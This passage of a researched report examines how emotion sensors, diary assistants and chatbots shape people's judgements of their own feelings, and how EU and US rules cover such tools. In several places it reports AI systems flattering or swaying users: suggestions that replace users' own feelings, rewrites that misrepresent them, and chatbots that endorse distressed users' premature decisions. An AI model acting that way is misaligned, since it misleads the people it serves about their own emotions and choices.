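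With the accurate algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. With the biased one, their tendency to overestimate rose from 0.6 points to 2.7. The noisy algorithm did not significantly bias them, presumably because its errors cancelled out. Longer exposure had larger effects. Over five blocks with only one algorithm, the accurate one reduced people's error by 3.6 points, and the biased one shifted their estimates by 5.0.

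Whether learning from a partner helps or harms people therefore depends on the kind of errors the partner makes as well as their size. A stress score that is 10 points too high as often as it is 10 points too low may mislead its user less in the long run than one that is always 10 points too high.

People said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured effects were about equal. Users' own reports are therefore weak evidence of whether a device has changed their judgement.

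### How the bias could keep growing

The experiment with faces completed one round of the loop, in which a network learned from people's answers and new people then saw the network's answers. A second round would begin if a developer trained another network on the new people's answers.

In an invented example, a group of sets of faces are all slightly happier than average. People working alone call 45% of them sad, so a network that is trained on those answers and can't tell the sets apart learns to call them all happy. People then work with a network that is biased towards "sad" on other sets, and start calling 53% of this group sad. The next network will learn to call the whole group sad. Its users will see even more "sad" answers, which could lead them to call most of another group sad too.

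The bias can grow only so far. Few people will call an obviously happy set of faces sad, and the original participants' bias faded when they worked without a network. A developer can also keep training on answers from people who have never seen the network's output.

Reviewers tend to adopt a model's labels, as they did in the text-labelling study by Schroeder and colleagues, so asking people to review those labels is not an adequate substitute. In that study, reviewers who knew that the suggestions came from an AI rated them about as helpful as the other reviewers did. The suggestions also did not save time.

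Inspecting the training data may not reveal the problem. Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes three experiments in which 769 people assessed a prototype that recognised facial expressions. In some versions, the happy faces used for training were mostly white and the sad ones mostly Black. Most people noticed no bias in the training pictures, and many became suspicious only when the system misclassified Black people's emotions. A bias of 3 points would be much harder to spot than this one.

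### Wrong labels, warnings and confidence scores

People can reject wrong emotion labels when the errors are large. In *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), 29 people reviewed a model's scores for how engaged students looked in webcam clips. In one round, the researchers replaced each score x with |100 − x|, so 90 became 10. The reviewers disagreed with most of these scores and corrected them. But a score of 10 for an attentive student is easy to question, and scores near 50 hardly changed.

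In another round, the researchers did not alter the scores but told people that the model had performed poorly in the past. People then disagreed with the scores more than they had without the warning. They had also taken part in the round with false scores, which may have made them more suspicious. Rejecting more scores is an improvement only if most of the additional scores rejected are wrong.

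A more specific warning may work better. Vicente and Matute told some of 175 students that an AI was wrong 20% of the time, told others that it was right 80% of the time, and gave the rest no information. Students told how often it was wrong followed fewer of its mistakes and acquired less of its bias than students told how often it was right. In a later experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people with AI assistance still made more errors than people who worked alone.

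Another common safeguard is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. The evidence comes from tasks that ask people whether two photographs show the same person. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that performance fell steeply when the AI's prediction was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces this over-reliance. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that people who had decided first were sceptical of advice that contradicted them. They felt confident rejecting wrong advice, but less confident accepting correct advice. However, the people in Glickman and Sharot's experiment also answered first and still became biased, so deciding first may protect the current answer but not later ones.

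Confidence scores could in principle help more. For the sets that the network couldn't tell apart, an accurate score of 53% would show people that it was almost guessing, which the word "sad" alone does not. The score would not remove the original bias of 3 points, because the network learned what counts as sad from biased answers.

The evidence on confidence scores is mixed and comes from other kinds of judgement. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that, in a high-stakes decision task, showing people an AI's confidence made them more likely to follow it when it was right and less likely when it was wrong. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether written statements were truthful after seeing a fictitious AI's verdict and confidence on a slider. They wrongly rejected confident accusations of lying. A high confidence score may not persuade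 people to accept a verdict they are reluctant to believe.

Explanations can also help people predict when a face-reading model will fail. In *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition*, Nahulanthran, Tian and colleagues (2025) showed 280 people 28 photographs of unposed expressions. The model had classified half of the photographs correctly. People named the emotion and guessed the model's answer without seeing it. Ideally, they would expect the model to agree with them on the photographs it got right and disagree on the others. Someone who always expected agreement would score 50%.

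People did better on this measure when they saw which facial movements the model had detected, such as a raised inner brow. Standard explanations that highlighted influential parts of the picture did not help significantly. Trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups, so questionnaires alone would not have revealed the benefit. People never saw the model's answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have resisted a wrong label.

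### From other people's faces to one's own feelings

People could absorb an emotion sensor's bias as they absorbed the network's, since a watch's past labels may shape how its owner rates the next meeting. But people have private evidence about themselves. Participants in the face experiment saw strangers for half a second and were often wrong, whereas someone judging their own stress can notice a tight jaw, remember an argument, and take their time. If this makes their judgement more accurate, the reliance formula gives the device less weight, and they may also be harder to sway. However, a label can affect the feeling it describes, which was not possible with photographs of faces.

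There is also no correct answer to check people's reports of their feelings against. Glickman and Sharot knew that 61% was too high because exactly half the sets were sadder. If the owners of a stress-tracking watch went from calling 50% of their evenings stressful to calling 61% stressful, they might have picked up the watch's bias, become better at noticing stress, or become more stressed. Randomly giving some owners a version that adds 10 points to every stress score would show whether the extra points changed their ratings, but not which group's ratings were closer to how they felt.

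## Diary tools and chatbots that put the user's feelings into words

The network in the face experiment gave one word and no reasons. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works from what a person has written. It can describe their feelings in whole sentences, point to the parts of the text that suggest them, and respond if the person disagrees. It can usually interpret phrases such as "not thrilled" correctly, which the word-counting mood meter could not.

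A chatbot's ability to explain its emotion labels and respond to objections makes the labels easier to question, but also easier to believe. Suppose someone writes that they argued with their sister and slept badly. The chatbot can cite both facts to support the label "overwhelmed", but it could cite the same facts to support "hurt". The facts are true because the person supplied them, but they don't show that the label is right. Arguing with the chatbot is a useful test only if it is more likely to withdraw a wrong label than a right one.

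### DiaryMate

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024) built DiaryMate, an online diary in which a language model, HyperCLOVA (a Korean counterpart of GPT-3), suggests sentences for the user to add. Twenty-four science and technology students in South Korea used it for ten days. They could type keywords or ask the model to continue what they had written, and each time they could choose from up to five sentences.

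The students wrote 215 entries. They asked for suggestions 932 times and used a suggested sentence in 434 of those cases, or about two per entry. Some of these sentences described events, while others expressed feelings or regrets, such as "I feel so stupid," though the model had no way to check whether the student felt that way.

The researchers interviewed 20 of the students. Some felt the model had influenced the mood of their entries without their noticing. One began with her own thoughts and emotions about the day but said that after reading the suggestions, "I forgot my feelings and followed what AI said." Another sometimes felt, on rereading her entries, that they were "someone else's story".

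People who deferred to the skin sensor thought it had detected something hidden in their bodies. The diary users took the model seriously because it seemed to show them what people normally feel. One accepted its sentences because people had written the text it learned from, and another said the suggestions were like seeing how five different people think. Reading the suggestions this way can mislead anyone whose reaction is unusual. If all five describe a break-up as sad, someone who is relieved may start to doubt their relief.

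The suggestions may also have helped people notice what they felt. When the model offered a student who fed street cats a sentence about hoping the cats would live long and healthy lives, she felt that she had been thinking the same thing. She may have been, but almost anyone who feeds street cats would agree with that sentence. Kim and colleagues did not collect mood ratings or include a comparison group that wrote without the model, so nobody knows how often the model's wording replaced a student's own view, or whether the students' feelings changed along with their diaries.

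One student put quotation marks around the sentences she took from the model, so that the diary would still feel like her own. The marks also make the diary a more reliable record, because someone who rereads their own unmarked diary a year later may take the model's words as evidence of how they felt.

### Tools that rewrite the user's account

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics*, reviewed 45 studies of tools that use language models to help people track or reflect on their emotions, 38 of which appeared in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Only one study used GPT-5, and many used GPT-4o or something older, so the evidence lags behind the models people now use. Participants were mostly young people at universities.

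Newer models can rewrite a whole account instead of adding a sentence. In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people, nearly all graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account from a more constructive point of view, keeping it in the first person. Participants rated their feelings and their own text before seeing the new version, then rated the new version and re-rated their feelings.

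| What people rated | Scale | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Negative feelings | 1 to 5 | −0.61 |
| Positive feelings | 1 to 5 | +0.05 |
| Intensity of emotion | 1 to 10 | −1.39 |
| How well the text fits who they are now | 1 to 5 | −1.29 |
| How well the text fits who they would like to be | 1 to 5 | +0.61 |
| How much the text feels like their own | 1 to 5 | −1.93 |

Negative feelings may have fallen partly because time had passed. People gave their first ratings just after writing about something stressful, when they probably felt worse than usual, and there was no comparison group. The drop in ownership is less surprising, since a model had rewritten the text, but the interviews suggest that the new version also misrepresented some people's feelings. One woman said it had "smoothed over all the jagged parts" that she wanted to keep. Another participant found theirs so positive that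 it made "my dark side seem even darker".

These people noticed the mismatch, whereas some DiaryMate users seem to have drifted towards the model's wording. Timing may explain the difference. Yang's participants had finished their own account before they saw the model's, so they could compare the two. The students using DiaryMate saw suggestions while they were still deciding what to write.

Yang and colleagues also asked directly about authenticity, which people may not complain about unless asked. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people who relied heavily on a language model to write an essay said it was less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with it as people who had written without a model. A diary company that measured only satisfaction could therefore miss the problem.

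### What naming a feeling does

A diary tool could change a feeling by naming it. Ariely, Mokady and colleagues (2026), in *Affect Labeling and Reappraisal as an Emotion Regulation Strategy*, define affect labelling as identifying one's current emotional experience and putting it into words. Early evidence that this can calm people came from brain imaging. *Cognitive strategies to regulate emotions* describes an experiment in which people had less activity in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, when they named the emotion in a face than when they matched the face to another with the same expression. However, the participants were naming someone else's emotion rather than their own.

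In *Affect labeling*, Levy-Gigi and Shamay-Tsoory (2022) tested how naming their own feelings affects people's distress. Participants looked at unpleasant photographs and chose which of two words better described how they felt. In comparison trials, they made a choice about a coloured frame instead. Among 63 people who saw very unpleasant photographs, choosing a word reduced distress, whether immediately or ten seconds later. In a second experiment with 79 people, choosing a word again reduced distress at very unpleasant photographs (p = 0.018) but increased it at milder ones (p = 0.011). This matters for diary tools because most days are not very distressing, although a mildly unpleasant photograph is only a rough stand-in for a mildly bad day.

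Naming a feeling can also make it harder to change afterwards. In *Emotion Naming Impedes Both Cognitive Reappraisal and Mindful Acceptance Strategies*, Nook, Satpute and Ochsner (2021) showed 80 people the same 24 unpleasant photographs twice. The second time, one group tried to feel better by imagining a less upsetting story behind each photograph. Another group did the same after saying aloud what emotion they felt. Unpleasant feelings fell by 1.66 points in the first group and by 0.63 in the second, on a scale that combined two 7-point ratings. A third group only named their emotions, and their feelings did not change significantly.

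Drawing on Barrett's theory, Nook and colleagues suggest that naming a vague feeling may "crystallize" it into a definite emotion that is harder to change. Another possible explanation is that people who had to name their emotion had less of the 12 seconds left to imagine a better story. The researchers ran a second experiment that controlled for time and added mindful acceptance, which means observing a feeling and letting it pass. The paper's title indicates that naming interfered with both imagining a better story and mindful acceptance.

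In these experiments, people either thought of the word themselves or picked it from two, and those who picked rated their choices as highly accurate (4.7 out of 5). A chatbot that tells someone "you sound angry" supplies a single word, which may not have the same effect as a chosen one. Choosing a word requires people to compare it with what they feel, and that comparison may be what calms them. If so, a word they accept without checking should calm them less. But if the word itself turns a vague feeling into a definite one, a supplied word could have just as strong an effect, and a wrong one could produce the wrong emotion. Much of the earlier research did supply the labels, but Nook and colleagues point out that these often described the picture ("cockroach") and not necessarily the viewer's feelings.

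### Chatbots that name and validate emotions

Chatbots routinely name people's emotions. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), chatbots usually responded to participants' emotional difficulties by reflecting the feelings back, with openings such as "That must've felt". Some participants said the chatbots made them feel heard.

Li and Shih, in *Managing Anger*, tested whether this kind of reply helps. They asked 1,208 employed Americans to describe a recent work incident that had made them angry and then discuss it with GPT-4o over at least five rounds of messages. The model always tried to help people see the incident differently. For about half of them, it also had instructions to identify their emotion, affirm it and claim to share it. The researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert called Emily Carter. Everyone rated their anger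 from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation.

Among people who knew it was an AI, anger fell by 1.18 points with validation and by 0.92 without it (p = 0.033). Among those who believed Emily Carter was human, it fell by 1.49 with validation and by 1.24 without. The AI's validation had a small benefit, about 0.18 standard deviations, and made no significant difference to a broader measure of negative feelings. The comparison between the AI and the supposed human is less reliable, because Li and Shih excluded 87 people who did not believe Emily Carter was human.

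This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that naming an emotion hinders reappraisal, even though the model named people's emotions and their anger fell further. Both groups had already identified the incident as one that made them angry, so the word was not new to them. The experiment tested the effect of affirming and sharing a known emotion, so it does not show what happens when a chatbot names a feeling that someone is unsure about, or gives it the wrong name.

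Validation also made the chatbot seem more expert. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated an emotionally sensitive chatbot as more knowledgeable and trustworthy than an insensitive one. A sympathetic reply could therefore lead people to put more trust in a chatbot's label for their feelings, even though sympathy is not evidence that the label is right.

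Other recent studies measured how people view talking to an AI, which can change without them changing their mind about what they feel. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. Only those who had initially preferred AI rated its support as better than a human's, but talking to an AI made people more likely to say they would choose one next time, whatever their initial preference. In a further study, 981 people talked to an AI every day for 28 days, and their preferences shifted from humans towards AI when the conversations were personal.

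*Scales, Reflections, and Conversations* let 33 people report their emotions for a week on a quick scale, in writing or in conversation with a language model. It examined how they used each method and how much detail they gave, but not whether the model's words influenced their reports. *AI-Based Writing Assistants for Emotional Tone* (Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg, 2026) found that people were more willing to accept advice on the tone of a negotiation message when it came from an AI that had analysed their text than when the advice was generic. The experiments measured whether people changed the message and how useful they found the advice. Changes to a message don't necessarily reflect what the writer feels, since a negotiator can add an angry sentence without being angry.

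### An experiment with wrong labels

No published experiment appears to have isolated how a wrong emotion label from a chatbot or voice assistant affects people's ratings of their own feelings. A suitable experiment would ask people to describe a recent event that had left them with mixed feelings, and to rate several emotions privately before seeing any reply. A chatbot would then respond to everyone with the same warmth and advice, except for one randomly varied sentence that named the emotion the person had rated highest, a different but plausible one, or none.

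The wrong emotion should be about as unpleasant and as intense as the right one, for example anger for someone who is mainly anxious. Otherwise, ratings could change simply because the reply cheered people up or upset them. After the reply, participants would rate all the emotions again. For example, people might start with anxiety at 6 out of 10 and anger at 3. If their anger stays at 3 when the reply names no emotion but rises to 4 when it names anger, the wrong label has raised their anger rating by one point. If the researchers only compared ratings before and after, they could not separate the effect of the label from the effect of describing the event.

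Higher anger ratings could still reflect a change in what people report rather than in what they feel. Skin conductance would not help much, because anger and anxiety both involve high arousal. The researchers could instead let people choose between drafting a complaint and asking a friend for reassurance, then ask them a few days later how the event had made them feel. They could also let half the participants reply to the chatbot, to test whether being able to dispute a label reduces its effect.

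### When the model agrees with the user

A model can also mislead people by repeating what they already think. DiaryMate's designers wanted its suggestions to fit the emotional tone of the text so far. If someone begins an entry gloomily, the model is likely to offer gloomy ways to continue, even if the writer would otherwise have cheered up by the end.

Chatbots often match their users' emotions. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) found that when users of companion chatbots expressed a strong emotion, the emotion scores of the chatbots' replies rose too, and interpreted this as a tendency to escalate. But a sympathetic reply such as "that sounds infuriating" could also raise the anger score. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbot's tone followed the user's but was more positive in 90% of cases, so matching someone's mood need not make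 it worse.

Agreeing with someone's interpretation of events may be riskier than matching their mood, because the interpretation can keep the emotion going. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested how strongly six commercial models endorsed a user's premature decision. On a scale from 0 to 100, endorsement averaged 18.6 when the user wrote neutrally and 31.5 when the user expressed distress. Even the higher average was far from full endorsement, but distressed people may most need a second opinion.

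An invented example shows how agreement can mislead. Suppose someone is angry because they think there is a 60% chance that a friend snubbed them. They describe the evening to a chatbot, which has only their side of the story. It would agree with 90% of people whose friends really had snubbed them and 80% of people who were mistaken. Its agreement should raise their estimate only to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.63

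But if they treat the chatbot as a witness who was there and would agree with only 30% of people who were mistaken, they will arrive at a probability of 0.82. They will be much surer of their anger, although they have learned almost nothing.

Some people ask chatbots to judge their reactions. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, analysed 114 conversations donated by users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. In 13 of them, users gave the chatbot authority over an emotionally important judgement, for instance by asking whether they were "overthinking" a relationship or whether their reaction was justified. This happened in 87 messages, less than 1% of those the users sent. Only two conversations showed signs that the chatbot had undermined a user's trust in themselves. People who donate their conversations may not be typical, and transcripts can't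 show what users concluded after closing the app.

Output that users disagree with can be more useful than output that confirms their feelings. In *Reimagining Personal Data* (2025), people saw images that AI generated from their personal data. Images that seemed accurate often strengthened the feelings they already had, but twelve participants said that an image that did not seem to match their data encouraged them to look at their experiences differently.

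Kim and colleagues similarly propose that a diary tool could offer both a favourable and a critical interpretation of the same event. They also suggest that the model could ask questions and leave the writing to the user. The wording of the questions would still matter, because "What made you angry?" supplies a label that "How did you feel?" would leave the user to choose.

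## Which emotion sensors European and American rules cover

The *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted in 2024, defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Such data, which include facial images, come from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The definition covers a chatbot that infers anger from someone's voice, but it excludes software that works only from the meaning of written words, such as a chatbot that infers anger from the text of a diary.

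*Recital 18* of the Act, reproduced by DATUREX, lists emotions such as happiness, anger, shame and excitement. It excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a camera that checks whether a pilot is getting tired is not an emotion recognition system. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, detecting a smile doesn't count either, but concluding that the smiling person is happy does. The Act therefore regulates inferring an emotion from a signal, which is the step where an emotion sensor has the most room for error.

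### What the Act requires

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines on it two days later (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban covers recruitment and probation periods, and inferences from faces, voices and keystrokes. The exceptions are narrow under the guidelines, so an employer can't justify general monitoring of stress levels as a health or safety measure.

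Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but counts as "high-risk". The provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, will have to assess the system's risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and state the results in the instructions. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

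Even then, models already on the market will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A company that first sells a watch model in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. It is uncertain whether an update to the stress algorithm would count as a significant change.

The postponement did not affect the duty to inform people. Since 2 August 2026, an organisation that uses an emotion recognition system (a "deployer") has had to tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) allow a written notice, a spoken notice or an icon, as long as people receive it by their first exposure. The notice does not have to explain why the system is there or how often it is wrong.

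### Applying the rules to four systems

| System | Emotion recognition under the Act? | Duties in December 2026 | Further duties from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch that shows its wearer a stress score | Probably, if stress counts as an emotion | Probably none for private use | High-risk duties for the maker, if it counts |
| Museum camera that names visitors' emotions | Yes | The museum must inform visitors | High-risk duties for the software's provider and the museum |
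| Mood meter that reads only text | No | Probably none | Probably none |
| Chatbot that infers feelings from typing | Only if it uses typing rhythm as well as, or instead of, words | The provider must ensure people know it is an AI; a business using the rhythm version must also disclose the emotion recognition | High-risk duties for the rhythm version |

Smartwatches are the hardest case. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to heise online's *Brussels Orders Algorithms*, the draft includes smartwatch AI that detects feelings from data such as heart rate. A watch that reports "anxious" would clearly qualify. Stress is less certain, because the Act's list of emotions omits it and the word has both a physical and an emotional meaning. The workplace guidelines' treatment of stress monitoring suggests that the Commission would include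 it. A score for energy or recovery looks more like a measure of fatigue, so it probably wouldn't qualify, even if the watch calculates it from the same heart-rate data.

A maker might try to avoid the rules by renaming its stress score "physical load". That could work if the product really describes only the body, but an authority could look at how the company advertises it. The maker could also invoke a general exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* reports that the Commission interprets such exemptions narrowly in the draft. The Commission's transparency guidelines classify all emotion recognition as high-risk unless the Act bans it.

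Someone who wears the watch privately is not a deployer and has no duty to inform anyone. It is unclear whether a maker that runs the stress analysis on its own servers counts as a deployer as well as a provider. If it does, it would have to tell wearers about the stress analysis, even though they probably bought the watch for that function. An employer who gave staff the same watch and monitored their stress would be subject to the workplace ban.

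The museum camera is a much clearer case. A museum in the EU that repeated the Munch tour today would have to tell visitors about the emotion recognition before filming them. From December 2027, it would also have to follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. But the Act excludes systems that exist solely for scientific research, which might cover an experiment but not a permanent attraction. The exemption for older high-risk systems also covers "operators", a term that includes deployers such as the museum, and its wording is not limited to the high-risk duties. A museum with an old camera might therefore argue that it does not even need to post a notice, though that would defeat the purpose of bringing the notice duty into force early.

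A museum could also print "you smiled four times" on the postcard instead of naming an emotion. The camera would then probably fall outside the definition, and the postcard would describe more accurately what the camera measured.

The rules don't cover the text mood meter because words are not biometric data. Hogan Lovells notes that the draft guidelines use similar reasoning for software that scans text for illegal content, which they don't count as biometric categorisation. This matters most at work. The Act's ban on inferring employees' emotions doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission's guidelines limit the ban to biometric systems. On that reading, a manager could analyse the mood of employees' messages without breaking the ban, although data protection law might still prevent it. A court could read the ban more broadly.

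The E-meter that moved at random inferred nothing from what people wrote, so it would probably not count as an AI system under the Act and would face the fewest rules, though it was the least accurate device in this field.

The chatbot, like the mood meter, is outside the definition if it infers frustration from the words "I give up", but it is covered if it uses behavioural characteristics such as typing speed, keystroke force or tone of voice. It is less certain whether the definition covers a general-purpose chatbot that can infer emotions from a voice but isn't intended to by its provider, because the definition depends on the system's purpose. Whichever signal a chatbot uses, its provider must make sure that people know they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious.

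### The American policy on wellness products

In the United States, much depends on what a company says its product is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, but its January guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), says it does not intend to examine low-risk products that companies sell only for general wellness, including managing stress and tracking sleep. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the law excludes wellness software from the definition of a medical device, whereas for hardware the FDA is choosing not to enforce its requirements.

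A company can therefore say that its product helps people manage stress, but not that it treats an anxiety disorder. It can also say that tracking sleep, work and exercise as part of a healthy lifestyle may help people live well with anxiety.

Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) points out that the revised policy expressly covers wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure and heart-rate variability. Companies may relate these measurements to stress or recovery but may not claim clinical accuracy. They must have validated any values their products show that mimic those used in medicine, for example through their own testing or published research.

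A watch that displays blood pressure needs such evidence, but one that displays a stress score from 0 to 100 probably doesn't, because the score has no obvious clinical counterpart. Being stricter about blood pressure makes sense, since a wrong figure could lead someone to neglect a dangerous condition. But the owner has no way to check a stress score with another instrument, as they could check blood pressure with an ordinary cuff.

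The policy therefore allows a company to sell a stress score without showing the FDA that it matches how stressed people feel. The FDA warns that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective. In the largest comparison with wearers' own ratings, the stress scores from a legally sold watch were almost unrelated to those ratings.

The FDA also treats risk as mostly physical. It asks whether a product is invasive or implanted, or uses technology such as lasers that could endanger people without specific controls. It acknowledges that an exercise monitor may be inaccurate, but does not consider this a safety risk if the company makes no medical claims. Under these criteria, a bad sleep score that makes someone with insomnia feel more tired would not count as a risk.

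### Being misled by a tool one chose

Neither the AI Act nor the FDA's policy directly addresses a person who buys an emotion sensor and comes to believe its mistakes. The Act does require providers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee those systems stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. That rule suits a company whose staff use emotion readings to make decisions about customers, but it does little for someone reading their own watch, who has no overseer.

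The accuracy requirement could help indirectly by forcing the maker to test the product. But under the Act, the instructions that report the results are for deployers, and private wearers are not deployers. It is unclear whether the maker would have to show wearers the accuracy figure.

The Act also bans some manipulative AI practices, as Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* notes. The ban could apply to an app that invented stress readings to frighten people into buying a treatment, if the app distorted their decisions and was likely to cause significant harm. An honestly designed but inaccurate sensor would not meet that test.

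A notice that emotion recognition is operating serves a different purpose, which is to prevent people from being analysed without knowing it. This is worthwhile in a shop or a museum, but someone wearing a stress watch already knows that it measures stress. They over-trust it because of what they believe about the measurement.

There is little reason to expect a notice saying "emotion recognition in use" to make anyone more sceptical of a reading. It might even increase trust, since people in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment deferred more to answers they thought came from an AI.

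For chatbots, the Commission hopes that disclosure will help people avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. Knowing that a sympathetic reply comes from a machine may stop someone from treating it as a friend's opinion, but it won't help them judge whether a statement like "you sound angry" is correct.

Information about errors would be more useful, but a single accuracy figure can mislead too. Suppose a watch correctly classifies 85% of stressed moments and 85% of calm ones, and its wearer is stressed 10% of the time. In 1,000 moments, the watch will flag 85 of the 100 stressed ones and wrongly flag 135 of the 900 calm ones. The maker could truthfully advertise 85% accuracy, yet about 61% of the stress alerts would be wrong.

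### Stricter rules or consumer law

One argument for stricter rules is that people may never find out that a stress score is wrong, so competition does little to reward accuracy. The people most affected may also be those with insomnia or a fear of bodily sensations, who are less able to dismiss a wrong reading. And if the concern is how a label affects the person who reads it, it makes little sense to regulate a label based on a pulse but not the same label based on a diary.

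However, there is still little evidence that consumer devices cause harm. Most effects in the experiments were short-lived or uncertain, more users report benefits than harm, and adults can take a watch off. Complying with the duties for high-risk systems costs money whatever the size of the risk, and this could push small companies out of the market or lead larger ones to remove features that some people find useful. The EU postponed those duties partly because of the compliance burden.

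Consumer law in the EU and the US already prohibits misleading claims, through the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the Federal Trade Commission's powers over deceptive advertising. It also applies to products that the AI Act does not cover. A company that sold the random E-meter as a working mood detector would be deceiving its customers whether or not the meter contained any AI.

Consumer law works well against a claim that someone can prove false. It is weaker against a stress score of 72, because the company decides what 72 means and can say it describes a physical state. A claim that a band knows its wearers better than they know themselves would be easier to challenge, but a company can stop making that claim and still show the score.

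On this evidence, the full high-risk requirements seem burdensome for a watch whose readings only its owner sees, while a notice alone does almost nothing about over-trust. A narrower rule would fit the problem better and could apply to any product that tells people what they feel, whether from their body or their writing. Companies could have to publish how often the product's labels match ratings people gave in daily life before seeing them, and how often guessing each person's usual mood would have matched. Regulators would need to test whether users understand these figures, since nobody has shown that the figures would change how people read a label about themselves.
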